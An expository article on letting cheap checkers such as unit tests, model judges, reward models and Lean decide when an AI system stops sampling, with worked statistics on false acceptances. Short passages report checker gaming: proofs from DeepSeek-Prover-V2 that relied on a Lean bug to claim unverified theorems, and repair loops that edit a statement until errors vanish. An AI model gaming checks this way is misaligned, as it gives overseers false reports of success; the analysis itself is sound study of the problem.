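# When a cheap checker decides that an AI system can stop: how acceptance comes apart from correctness

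## What does it mean to let a cheap checker decide when to stop?

Test-time compute is the computation an AI system uses to answer a question after training. A language model can answer immediately, but it often gets more questions right if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning, or if it produces many answers and the system keeps one. Whoever runs the system must then decide how many answers to generate, how long the model should reason before each, and when to stop.

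The length of reasoning is the easiest of these to set by hand. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes "budget forcing", in which software either cuts the reasoning off at a maximum length or makes the model continue by suppressing the marker that would end it and appending the word "Wait". Drawing several answers in parallel is the most common way to use extra compute, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). Deciding when to stop is harder. Ideally, a system would stop once its answer is right, but nobody knows whether it is right while the system is running, so the stopping rule has to use a stand-in. Many rules stop when the model is confident or its answers agree, but Wang, Tsang and Qian (2026) object in *AERA* that confidence in the current answer is not the same as correctness. Other systems run a cheap checker, such as a set of software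 tests, on each answer and stop when one passes.

An automatic method for choosing among a model's answers can miss a correct one that the model has already produced. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) took 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics questions, and drew 10,000 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among those drawn, rose from 82.9% at 100 answers to 98.44% at 10,000, or 126 of the 128 problems. But a user wants one answer. The paper tested three automatic ways of picking it, and the largest improvement any of them made over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the released answers and found that plain majority voting picked a correct answer for about 43%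 of problems.

Coverage may overstate the model's ability a little here, since only the final answer counts and some correct answers among 10,000 tries could be lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues graded by hand the reasoning behind 105 correct answers on an easier benchmark, GSM8K, and found more than 90% of it sound, so guessing probably explains little of the gap. The percentages are from 2024 and are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but a vote still fails on any problem where some wrong answer is more common than the right one.

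### Generator, checker and oracle

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model writes one, and a few unit tests run it on sample lists and compare the results with the correct answers. If every test passes, the programmer accepts the code and moves on.

The model is the generator, and the tests are the checker, which most papers call a verifier. The oracle is whatever defines true correctness, and it either takes too many resources to consult on every attempt or is unavailable while the system runs. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) uses these terms to describe a loop in which the generator proposes candidates, the cheap checker scores them, and the process ends when one looks acceptable. The oracle's label stays hidden throughout. The oracle need not be infallible. In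 the paper's protein-design experiments, the checker is the structure-prediction program ESMFold, and the oracle is AlphaFold 3, another such program that needs more computation.

The positive-numbers task is number 30 in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python exercises. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) includes an answer to it from an older code model, CodeGen-6B. The function keeps the positive items but also converts each of them to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. It passes all the original tests, which contain only whole numbers, but fails HumanEval+, an extended test suite that includes decimals. If the original tests are the checker and the extended suite is the oracle, a search that stopped at this function would have returned a wrong answer.

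### Three ways to use the verdict

The simplest procedure is stop-at-first-pass. The system samples an answer and runs the checker on it. If the answer passes, the system returns it. Otherwise it samples again, and it returns nothing if all N samples in its budget fail. If each sample passes with probability s and the budget is large enough, the system needs 1/s samples on average. Easy tasks therefore finish quickly, and hard ones use most of the computation.

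Best-of-n needs a checker that gives scores, because the system draws n answers and returns the one that scores highest. The checker doesn't affect when the search ends, since n is fixed in advance, but it decides which answer counts as finished. The system always returns an answer, even if all n are poor. "Rejection sampling" usually means stopping at the first answer that passes, but OpenAI uses it as another name for best-of-n in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law.

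In checker-guided repair, the system generates one answer and, if it fails, gives the generator details of the failure, such as the error message or the failed test. The generator revises its answer and the checker runs again, until an answer passes or the budget runs out. Each revision depends on earlier verdicts, so the answers are no longer independent draws, and probabilities measured on isolated answers may not hold inside the loop.

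### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Four counts are enough to define the quantities that matter. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper from Bud Ecosystem, works through an example in which 1% of proposed answers are correct. The checker looks excellent because it accepts 90% of correct answers and only 1% of wrong ones. The following table shows the counts for 10,000 samples.

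| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong answer | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The chance that one sample is correct, p, is 100/10,000, or 1%. The true-accept rate τ is the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer: 90/100, or 90%. The false-accept rate f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one: 99/9,900, or 1%. The chance that a sample passes at all is s = τp + f(1 − p), here 1.89%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

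precision = τp / (τp + f(1 − p)) = 90/189 ≈ 48%.

More than half of the answers this checker accepts are wrong. It accepts only 1% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, but wrong answers outnumber right ones by 99 to 1, so it accepts more wrong answers than right ones. Precision therefore depends on both the checker and the generator, and tests that are trustworthy with one model can be nearly useless with another.

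Coverage does not depend on the checker. For N independent samples on a single task, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one sample is correct. If p is 1%, coverage is about 63% after 100 samples. The formula overstates coverage when p is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time, and Iyengar notes that ten samples would give 96% coverage if all problems were equally hard. Coverage calculated from the measured solve rates is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

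The literature uses "false positive rate" for two different numbers in this table. Iyengar uses it for f, the chance that a wrong answer passes, which is 1% here. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of passing answers that are wrong (one minus precision), which is 99/189, or 52%. Readers who confuse the two can get the direction of a finding backwards. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have the higher false positive rate on HumanEval. Iyengar, using their released samples, finds that f rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and presents this as a replication.

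Both findings can be true because a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch but much rarer. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time (invented accuracies), Iyengar's two values of f apply to them, and every correct answer passes. Of 1,000 answers from the strong model, 100 are wrong and 31 of those pass, about 3% of everything accepted. Of 1,000 answers from the weak model, 900 are wrong and 13 or 14 of those pass, about 12% of everything accepted.

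The same table also covers terms used in other papers. In their theoretical model, Stroebl and colleagues call τ "completeness" and 1 − f "soundness". Hegazy and colleagues control the "false discovery rate", the expected fraction of accepted answers that the oracle would reject. For a single returned answer, this is the probability that the acceptance was false.

### What each kind of checker misses

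Unit tests miss errors on inputs their author did not think of. Stroebl and colleagues found, for example, accepted programs that dropped duplicates when sorting or ran too slowly on large inputs. Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues tested the solutions listed as correct in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, against the dataset's own test suites, and some of these solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) counts 28 defects in the checker of one software project. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted wrong work, and in all but one case the developers had at first blamed the model.

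For a stopping rule, a false acceptance is usually much worse than a false rejection, because it ends the search with a wrong answer, while a false rejection only leads to another draw. The exception is a task on which the checker rejects every correct answer the generator can produce. More sampling then only gives wrong answers more chances to pass.

A model judge is a language model that reads an answer and decides whether it is right. It can be used where no test exists, but it tends to miss errors that sound plausible. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight such judges on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A judge picked at random accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. These are older models too, but accepting half of the wrong answers makes them much less reliable than the word "verifier" suggests.

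Reward models produce a score with no natural pass mark, so someone has to choose the threshold for accepting an answer. Developers train these models to predict which answers people prefer, so they can give a high score to a wrong answer that people like. Iyengar tested 19 reward models with a fixed threshold. For 16 of them, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter generator passed more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. Re-tuning the threshold for each generator removed the difference. A threshold set for an older generator may therefore be too lenient for a newer one.

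A majority vote counts matching answers and uses agreement as evidence of correctness, without inspecting the answers themselves. This takes little compute, but it only works for questions whose answers a program can compare, such as numbers. The vote can't pick out rare correct answers, which is why the MATH curve flattened. When an extra sample solved a hard problem for the first time, it added to coverage but was outvoted.

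Proof checkers are the strongest of these checkers. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, has a small trusted core, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if it establishes the stated theorem. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles, which is nearly right when a person has fixed the theorem in advance. Even then, the formal statement may not match what its author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and found 398 defects that a machine could certify. Some are small translation errors. For example, "positive integer" becomes a natural number, which allows zero, or a subtraction evaluates 2 − 3 as 0. In one problem, the hypotheses contradicted each other, so Lean accepted a trivial proof.

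The gap widens when the model writes the statement as well. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026), an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also satisfied two model judges that they meant the same as the original. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures. Newer models have largely closed this gap. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 combined, a later review found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 well-formed statements that the judge had rejected, so most of those rejections were the judge's mistakes.

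### Goodhart's law in a stopping rule

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways in which this happens. In its basic model, which describes a checker almost exactly, someone cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts whatever has M above a threshold c.

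In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. This happens with a stopping rule when a program whose output order varies between runs passes a flaky test by luck and the search ends.

The extremal variant of Goodhart's law concerns scores far outside the range where anyone has compared the proxy with the goal. A rule that keeps sampling until a reward model gives a near-perfect score may end up with answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. This is one way that overoptimisation happens, where the score rises while true quality falls.

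Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy directly and this does not advance the goal. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) points out that it does not occur when one only samples and selects, so drawing independent samples and stopping at the first that passes avoids it. Checker-guided repair can still produce it. For example, an agent that edits a Lean statement until the error messages stop can end up with a valid statement of a different theorem.

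The adversarial variant needs another agent whose goal differs from that of the person setting the rule. A generator rewarded in training for passing the check comes close to being such an agent, because the training reinforced any output that passed, however it did so. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that let one search command report success without a verified theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug.

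## How often is the first accepted answer wrong?

If the system stops at the first answer the checker accepts, each draw on a single task has probability τp of ending the search with a correct answer and probability f(1 − p) of ending it with a wrong one. The system draws again with probability 1 − s, where s = τp + f(1 − p).

The search ends correctly on draw k only if the first k − 1 answers all fail and the next one is correct and passes. That has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × τp. Adding this up over the first N draws gives the success formula:

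success within N draws = (τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor in the large brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes. The fraction τp/s is the precision from the previous section. As N grows, the bracketed factor approaches 1, so the success rate rises towards τp/s, its upper limit, which is called the precision ceiling.

On a single task, drawing more samples doesn't change the precision of an accepted answer, because N appears only in the bracket. Every draw comes from the same distribution, so an answer that passes on the thousandth draw is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. A larger budget makes a search more likely to end with an accepted answer, but it raises the chances of a right answer and a wrong one in the same proportion.

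Iyengar proves the formula for a procedure that draws all N answers, then returns a random one of those that passed. The formula also holds when the system stops at the first pass, because the answers arrive in random order and the first to pass is already a random pick. Once one answer has passed, drawing more doesn't help if the checker gives only pass or fail.

The ceiling can be very low on a hard task. If p = 0.01 and the checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones (τ = 1, f = 0.05), then s = 0.0595 and the ceiling is 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%. Coverage at 100 draws is 63%, but stop-at-first-pass returns a correct answer only 17% of the time, because a wrong one usually passes first. The loss is much smaller with ten draws, where coverage is 9.6% and success is 7.7%. Iyengar shows that false acceptances can lower success by at most N × f, so a checker that rarely errs is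 almost as good as a perfect one until N gets close to 1/f.

### Acceptance multiplies the odds

The same result is easier to use in terms of odds, as Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law*. The odds of correctness are the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Before the check they are p/(1 − p). Dividing the chance of a correct pass, τp, by the chance of a wrong pass, f(1 − p), gives the odds after it:

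odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × τ/f.

When a checker with τ = 1 and f = 0.05 accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by 20. If the generator is right half the time, the odds become 20 to 1, or 95% precision. If it is right once in a hundred tries, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, which is the 17% above. Reaching 95% precision in that case would require multiplying the odds by 19 × 99 = 1,881, so f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%. If τ and f are equal, the factor is 1 and the checker's verdict carries no information.

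The rule agrees well with replayed data. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) used reward models to check stored answers from Llama-3.1-8B to problems from MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It included only problems that the model solves less than 30% of the time. The thresholds let through about 5% of wrong answers, and the budget averaged two draws per problem. The measured precision in the last column is the share of problems truly solved divided by the share with any accepted answer.

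| Checker and problems | Mean p | τ | f | Precision from odds rule | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen process reward model, MATH-500 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 62% | 64% |
| InternLM2 reward model, MATH-500 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 17% | 20% |
| ArmorRM, GPQA | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 12% | 11% |

All three checkers have the same false-accept rate, f, so f alone is a poor guide to how far to trust an accepted answer. ArmorRM passed correct and wrong answers equally often, so its precision equaled the generator's success rate. The generator is an old and fairly weak model, but the odds rule holds for any model because it depends only on the three rates.

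Both rates depend on the generator as well as the checker, which is why f differed so much between Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o on the same tests. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) define the rates as shares of a particular generator's output in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. The formula therefore applies even to a test suite that always gives the same verdict on the same program, because the randomness comes from the generator.

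### Why the wrong share grows over a mixed set of tasks

Stroebl and colleagues found that on HumanEval, the share of accepted answers that were wrong increased with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the formula above, because the formula describes a single task and a benchmark contains many tasks of different difficulty.

Suppose half the tasks are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.01), with τ = 1 and f = 0.05 for both. The system can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. For 1,000 tasks, the success formula gives the following expected results, each rounded separately.

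| Limit on draws per task | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Precision | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 37 | 708 | 87% | 218 |
| 4 | 470 | 113 | 417 | 81% | 357 |
| 10 | 514 | 215 | 271 | 71% | 300 |
| 50 | 556 | 420 | 23 | 57% | 136 |
| None | 560 | 440 | 0 | 56% | 120 |

In every row, 95% of accepted answers are correct on the easy tasks and 17% on the hard ones. The rows differ only in the mix of easy and hard tasks that have finished. Nearly all the easy tasks finish within a few draws, and after that almost every newly accepted answer comes from a hard task. Removing the ten-draw limit adds 46 right answers and 225 wrong ones.

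The number of draws therefore helps predict whether an answer is right, though it would not if the task's difficulty were known. In this example, an answer that passes on the first draw is right 87% of the time, compared with 45% for one that passes on the fifth and 18% for one that passes on the tenth. After four failures in a row, there is a 94% chance that the task is a hard one.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to collect training data for mathematical reasoning, found a similar rise. It grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before one passed an automatic checker, and human experts then regraded a sample of the passing answers. The experts judged 28% wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models regraded the same groups and gave much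 lower error rates, but the groups ranked in the same order. The mixture explains this pattern, although the checker may also be more lenient on harder problems, which would have the same effect.

Rao and colleagues also argue that almost all of the latest passes are spurious. They estimate a problem's pass rate as 1/N if its first pass comes on draw N. Once 1/N drops below f, their estimate of p is zero, so they count every such pass as false. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, because it relies only on each problem's own short record. In the two-type example, the wrong share of late passes levels off at 83%, the same as for a hard task. It would approach 100% only if some tasks were impossible or nearly impossible for the generator.

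### Why the best number of draws is finite

A wrong answer is often worse than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and giving up scores zero, with no penalty for extra draws. The last column of the table then shows the total score, which is highest with a limit of four draws. An answer accepted on the fourth draw is right 58% of the time, so accepting it gains points on average. On the fifth draw that falls to 45%, and accepting an answer would lose points on average.

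No such limit exists for one task of known difficulty. If the generator fails on a task with known p, the next draw has the same expected payoff as the last, even when each draw carries a fixed penalty. The system should therefore either keep sampling until something passes or never start. If it knew which tasks were easy, the best policy with these payoffs would be to sample without limit on those and skip the hard ones, which would score 452 points per 1,000 tasks. The best fixed limit scores 357, because the system has to learn from failures which tasks are hard. Uncertainty about p on a single task has the same effect as a mixture of easy and hard tasks, since every failure is evidence that p is low.

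The best limit on samples also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is less than about a fifth of the reward for a right answer, even the hard tasks are worth attempting, and the system should sample until something passes. If it is more than about 6.8 times the reward, even the first sample loses points on average, and the system should not try at all. For penalties between these two values, the best limit is finite.

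Stroebl and colleagues published a model of the same kind, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests pass every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.7, 1 or 2 times the reward for a right one, the best limit is three, two or one draws, respectively. Their hard tasks are far easier than those in the example above, but the limits are still low because f is much higher.

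### Hard tasks stop before a correct answer appears

False acceptances also reduce the computation spent on hard tasks. With no limit on the number of draws, a search takes 1/s draws on average, which is about 1.9 for an easy task in the example and about 17 for a hard one. A correct answer to a hard task takes 100 draws on average to appear, so the search usually ends with a wrong answer long before then.

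An operator who tracks only the computation used and the pass rate might prefer the flawed checker to a perfect one. With a perfect checker, easy tasks would take 2 draws and hard tasks 100, or 51 on average. With the flawed checker, the average falls to 9.4 and every task still gets an answer. Most of that reduction comes from cutting short the long searches that the hard tasks needed.

Bae replayed samples released by Brown and colleagues to measure how false accepts affect a budget of attempts shared across problems. One experiment gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, an average of 16 attempts per problem on 128 MATH problems. The model's stored samples contained no correct answer for 64% of these problems. The baseline policy tried the unsolved problems in turn, while a second policy used a related model's past results to favour problems that looked solvable. With a perfect checker,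 the second policy solved 11.1 percentage points more of the problems than the baseline. This advantage fell to 6.7 points when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and to 0.6 points when it accepted 5%.

The advantage disappeared because a problem leaves the pool as soon as any answer passes. An impossible problem has no correct answers, so it stays until the checker falsely accepts one, which takes 1/f draws on average, or 20 draws when f is 5%. Within a budget of 16 attempts per problem, false acceptances cleared most of the impossible problems, and both policies ran out of problems to work on, so the informed policy had nothing left to save. In contrast, the informed policy kept its whole advantage when the checker rejected 20% of correct answers.

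Bae also shows that, when pass rates are known, checker errors do not change the best order in which to try the problems. The system should still start with those it is most likely to solve. But Bae's objective counts only correct answers. If it also penalised wrong ones, some problems at the end of the queue would not be worth trying.

### What the formula assumes

The success formula applies only when the draws on a task are independent and have the same p, τ and f. Repeatedly sampling the same prompt at a fixed temperature meets these conditions because each run starts afresh, but checker-guided repair does not.

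If the draws resemble each other more than independent samples would, extra sampling helps less than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, every draw is a copy of the first, and a thousand draws succeed no more often than one. Bae notes that correlation also affects adaptive policies. Each failure provides less information when attempts are correlated, so a system that treats them as independent overestimates the chance that a task is hard.

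Iyengar says the model leaves out duplicated answers, a form of dependence that may bias it at large N. But repetition is harmless if it only reflects a generator that strongly favours a few answers. Suppose 90% of a generator's wrong answers to a task are the same program. If that program passes the tests, f on this task is at least 90%, and if it fails, f is at most 10%. The formula works in either case with the task's own f, but not with an average over many tasks.

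Averaging causes errors more often than dependence does, because most published rates pool many tasks. Iyengar found that the public tests in CodeContests had a false-accept rate of zero on most tasks and a high rate on a few. In an invented example, hard tasks have p = 0.01 and τ = 1, and f is zero on half of them and 10% on the other half. Using the average f of 5% gives a ceiling of 17%, but the true ceiling is 55%, because every accepted answer is correct on the half where f is zero.

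The rates can also vary with difficulty. Iyengar found that a model judge reviewing patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, was more lenient on easy issues. Letting the rates differ between issues cut the error of the success forecasts from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points.

### Errors over a chain of accepted steps

An agent often builds each step on the last, accepting one result before it moves to the next. Let q be the chance that an accepted step is wrong, which is one minus the precision. If every step has the same q and the final result is right only when all n steps are, then

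chance that the chain fails = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove that if a system retries each step until the checker accepts it, the chance of failure is at most nq and the system needs n/s draws on average.

Small error rates compound over a chain of steps. The easy task above has q = 4.8%, so a chain of ten such steps fails 39% of the time and a chain of twenty fails 62% of the time. Keeping the ten-step failure rate at 10% requires a q of about 1%, which at p = 0.5 means lowering f from 5% to about 1%.

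Replacing one of the ten easy steps with the hard task does far more damage, lowering the chain's success rate to 11%. Using the average q for all ten steps would predict 26%. Averaging over unequal steps always overestimates a chain's reliability, so the step most likely to go wrong is worth measuring separately.

The formula also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Aksu gives bounds that hold without this assumption if every step must be right. The chain's success rate is at most that of its least reliable step and at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates. For ten steps with q = 4.8%, this puts success between 52% and 95%, compared with 61% under independence. The upper end applies if all the errors fall in the same runs, perhaps because one misreading of the task spoils every step.

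Zhao and colleagues tested whether errors compound this way in GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers. The test had no checker, so q was the model's own error rate, which they had measured beforehand at 4.9% per step. The formula predicted that 45% of the chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did, which is within sampling error. However, the error rate varied sharply between points in a chain, so a single q can predict the overall success rate reasonably well and still be wrong about individual steps.

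Error rates can be much lower when the steps are easy for the model. In another test, Zhao and colleagues linked MATH-500 problems into chains of 16, where each problem needed the previous answer. GPT-6 Astra worked through them one at a time, with an accept-or-reject check after each. It got every step right in all 70 chains, compared with 64 of 70 when it answered each chain in a single call. The comparison doesn't isolate the checker's effect, because working step by step also changed what the model saw in each prompt. Still, all 1,120 checked steps were correct, so q is well below 1% on problems like these.

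## What happens when unit tests decide that code is finished?

To use the success formula, we need to measure p, τ and f. Code is convenient for this because a short test suite can serve as the checker and a much longer one as the oracle. Stroebl and colleagues did this with HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of Python exercises. They accepted an answer if it passed the original tests, and counted it as correct if it also passed the oracle's extended tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Jiawei Liu and colleagues (2023) created these in the EvalPlus project by adding many more test cases to both benchmarks.

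They collected at least 200 answers per task from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on most MBPP tasks. The models ranged from small open ones, such as CodeGen-6B and Vicuna-7B, to GPT-4o. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, although they revised the paper in March 2026. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the reasons behind them may still apply.

Stroebl and colleagues dropped 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks because some answers passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This removed the cases where the original tests rejected correct code, so τ is effectively 1 and the study measures only false acceptances. They dropped another 28 MBPP tasks on which every answer that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because the extended suite, the study's oracle, mishandled large numbers. That left 150 HumanEval tasks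 and 321 MBPP tasks.

False acceptances were common on some tasks and rare on others. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted answers were wrong.

The researchers read ten of the wrongly accepted programs. Some contained plain errors. For an MBPP task that asks for the difference between the first even and the first odd number in a list, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that returned the absolute value, which loses the sign. Other cases were less clear, such as a CodeT5p-16B program that raised an error when given an empty list. The extended tests required it to return an empty list, but the exercise arguably allows either. Some of the measured false acceptances may therefore be disagreements about what the task meant.

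### Why a weak model may never catch up

Repeated sampling is attractive because it can make a cheap model outscore an expensive one. Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. With five attempts, it solved more issues than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, for less than a third of the price. But the study used the same tests to select patches and to grade them, so a wrong patch that passed counted as a solved issue.

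Stroebl and colleagues could detect wrong answers that passed because they used one test suite to accept answers and another to judge whether they were correct. The share of passing answers that were wrong fell almost linearly as a model's accuracy on a single attempt rose. In many cases, a weak model's passing answers were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so the weak model can't match GPT-4o however many samples it generates.

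Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass the tests. Resampling until an answer passes can raise its accuracy to at most 88%, and takes about nine draws on average. A model that is right 90% of the time does better with one unchecked answer. The limit also depends on the tests. If a better test suite let only 0.5% of wrong answers pass, the weak model's limit would rise to 96%.

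The measured ceilings for the weakest models may be too high. The main estimates leave out tasks on which a model never produced a passing answer, and these are probably the hardest tasks for it. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, produced no passing answer on a substantial share of HumanEval tasks in 1,000 attempts at each.

### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl and colleagues looked for the best limit on attempts by replaying 200 stored answers per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders. An accepted answer earned one point if it was correct and lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on the run, if it was wrong. A task with no accepted answer scored zero. Computation did not reduce the score, so only wrong answers could make a limit worthwhile.

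When a wrong answer carried no penalty, more attempts could only help. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. A theoretical model, using values measured on HumanEval+, also gave limits. At a penalty of 10, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model.

This cutoff follows from the values for Llama 3.1 8B in the previous section. On its first attempt, the model has a 56% chance of returning a correct answer and an 11% chance of returning a wrong one that passes. Even the first attempt therefore loses points on average once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about five times the reward for a right one. The penalty may be much smaller if a programmer reviews the code before using it, and could be far larger in security-critical software.

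The best limit on attempts also varied between models, especially when the penalty was low. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B. It rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and many more attempts were worthwhile for them. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

A possible reason is that wrong answers from stronger models pass the tests more often, as Iyengar found. On a task that the model cannot solve, a false acceptance takes 1/f draws on average, which is about 3 for GPT-4o (f = 31%) and 67 for Vicuna-7B (f = 1.5%). A stronger model solves its easy tasks quickly, and wrong answers to its hard tasks are then accepted within a few more draws. Both happen more slowly with a weaker model. This explanation fits the pattern, but nobody has tested it directly.

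### Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but tests catch fewer of them

Iyengar's finding about f is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result because strong models make far fewer mistakes. In the earlier example, f is 21 times as high for the strong model (p = 0.9) as for the weak one (p = 0.1), but the strong model's odds of a correct answer are 81 times as high. As a result, about 3% of the strong model's passing answers are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

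That advantage disappears on harder tasks. If f stays at 31% while the strong model's accuracy falls to 70%, 12% of its passing answers are wrong, the same as for the weak model. At 30% accuracy, 42% are wrong. Anyone who switches to a stronger model to attempt harder work may therefore accept a larger share of wrong answers than before, even with the same tests.

Stronger models tend to have a higher f. Iyengar reports a rank correlation between accuracy and f of 0.97 for 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 for 10 models on MBPP, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. The three generators tested on CodeContests followed the same pattern.

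There are at least two plausible explanations. Weak models may write many programs that fail almost any test, while strong models' incorrect programs often fail only on unusual inputs. Strong models may also make most of their mistakes on tasks with unclear instructions or weak tests, where wrong answers pass easily. Both explanations could be true, and the reported correlations are not enough to tell them apart.

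With reward models, Iyengar could remove the effect by resetting the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A test suite that every answer must pass in full has no such threshold, so the operator can only improve the tests or measure f again whenever the generator changes.

### Passing patches in real repositories

HumanEval exercises are a few lines long, but most software work involves changing a large existing program. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. One set of tests checks that the patch fixes the issue, and another checks that existing features still work. The model is not given either set. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers selected by hand in 2024 to exclude unfair ones.

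These tests are probably better than what an agent would have in practice. Developers wrote many of them alongside the human fix. A new issue has no such tests yet, so an agent would have to rely on the project's older tests or write its own.

SWE-bench's tests accept many wrong patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a tool called PatchDiff to find passing patches that behaved differently from the human fix. The researchers inspected 30% of these patches by hand and judged 22 of those inspected (28.6%) to be incorrect. They estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, and that this inflated the tested systems' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Running all of the developers' tests would have missed half of the 22 incorrect patches.

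These two averages give a rough value for f. If 11.0% of passing patches make up 6.4 points of the score, about 58% of all patches passed. Assuming that the tests rejected no correct patches, about 52% of all patches were correct and 48% were wrong. The wrong patches that passed were 6.4% of all patches, so f is about 6.4/48, or 13%. With the same f, on an issue that an agent fixes only one time in ten, more than half of the passing patches would be wrong.

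But f can't be 13% on every issue. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, 44% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had no passing patch after 250 attempts. If f were even 1%, about 92% of the issues without a correct patch would have had at least one false acceptance by then. So for that model, f must have been well below 1% on most of the 44%. As in CodeContests, the tests seem to be very reliable on many tasks and weak on others. False acceptances from repeated sampling would come from the tasks with weak tests, and we can't tell from the audits of submitted patches how many there would be after 250 attempts.

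Stronger tests give a higher estimate of how many accepted patches are wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified for SWE-ABS, a method that adds tests designed to catch faulty patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, because the new tests can also be wrong. Before the main evaluation, SWE-ABS's developers inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests that depended on details of the human fix. They revised or removed those tests, but others like them may remain.

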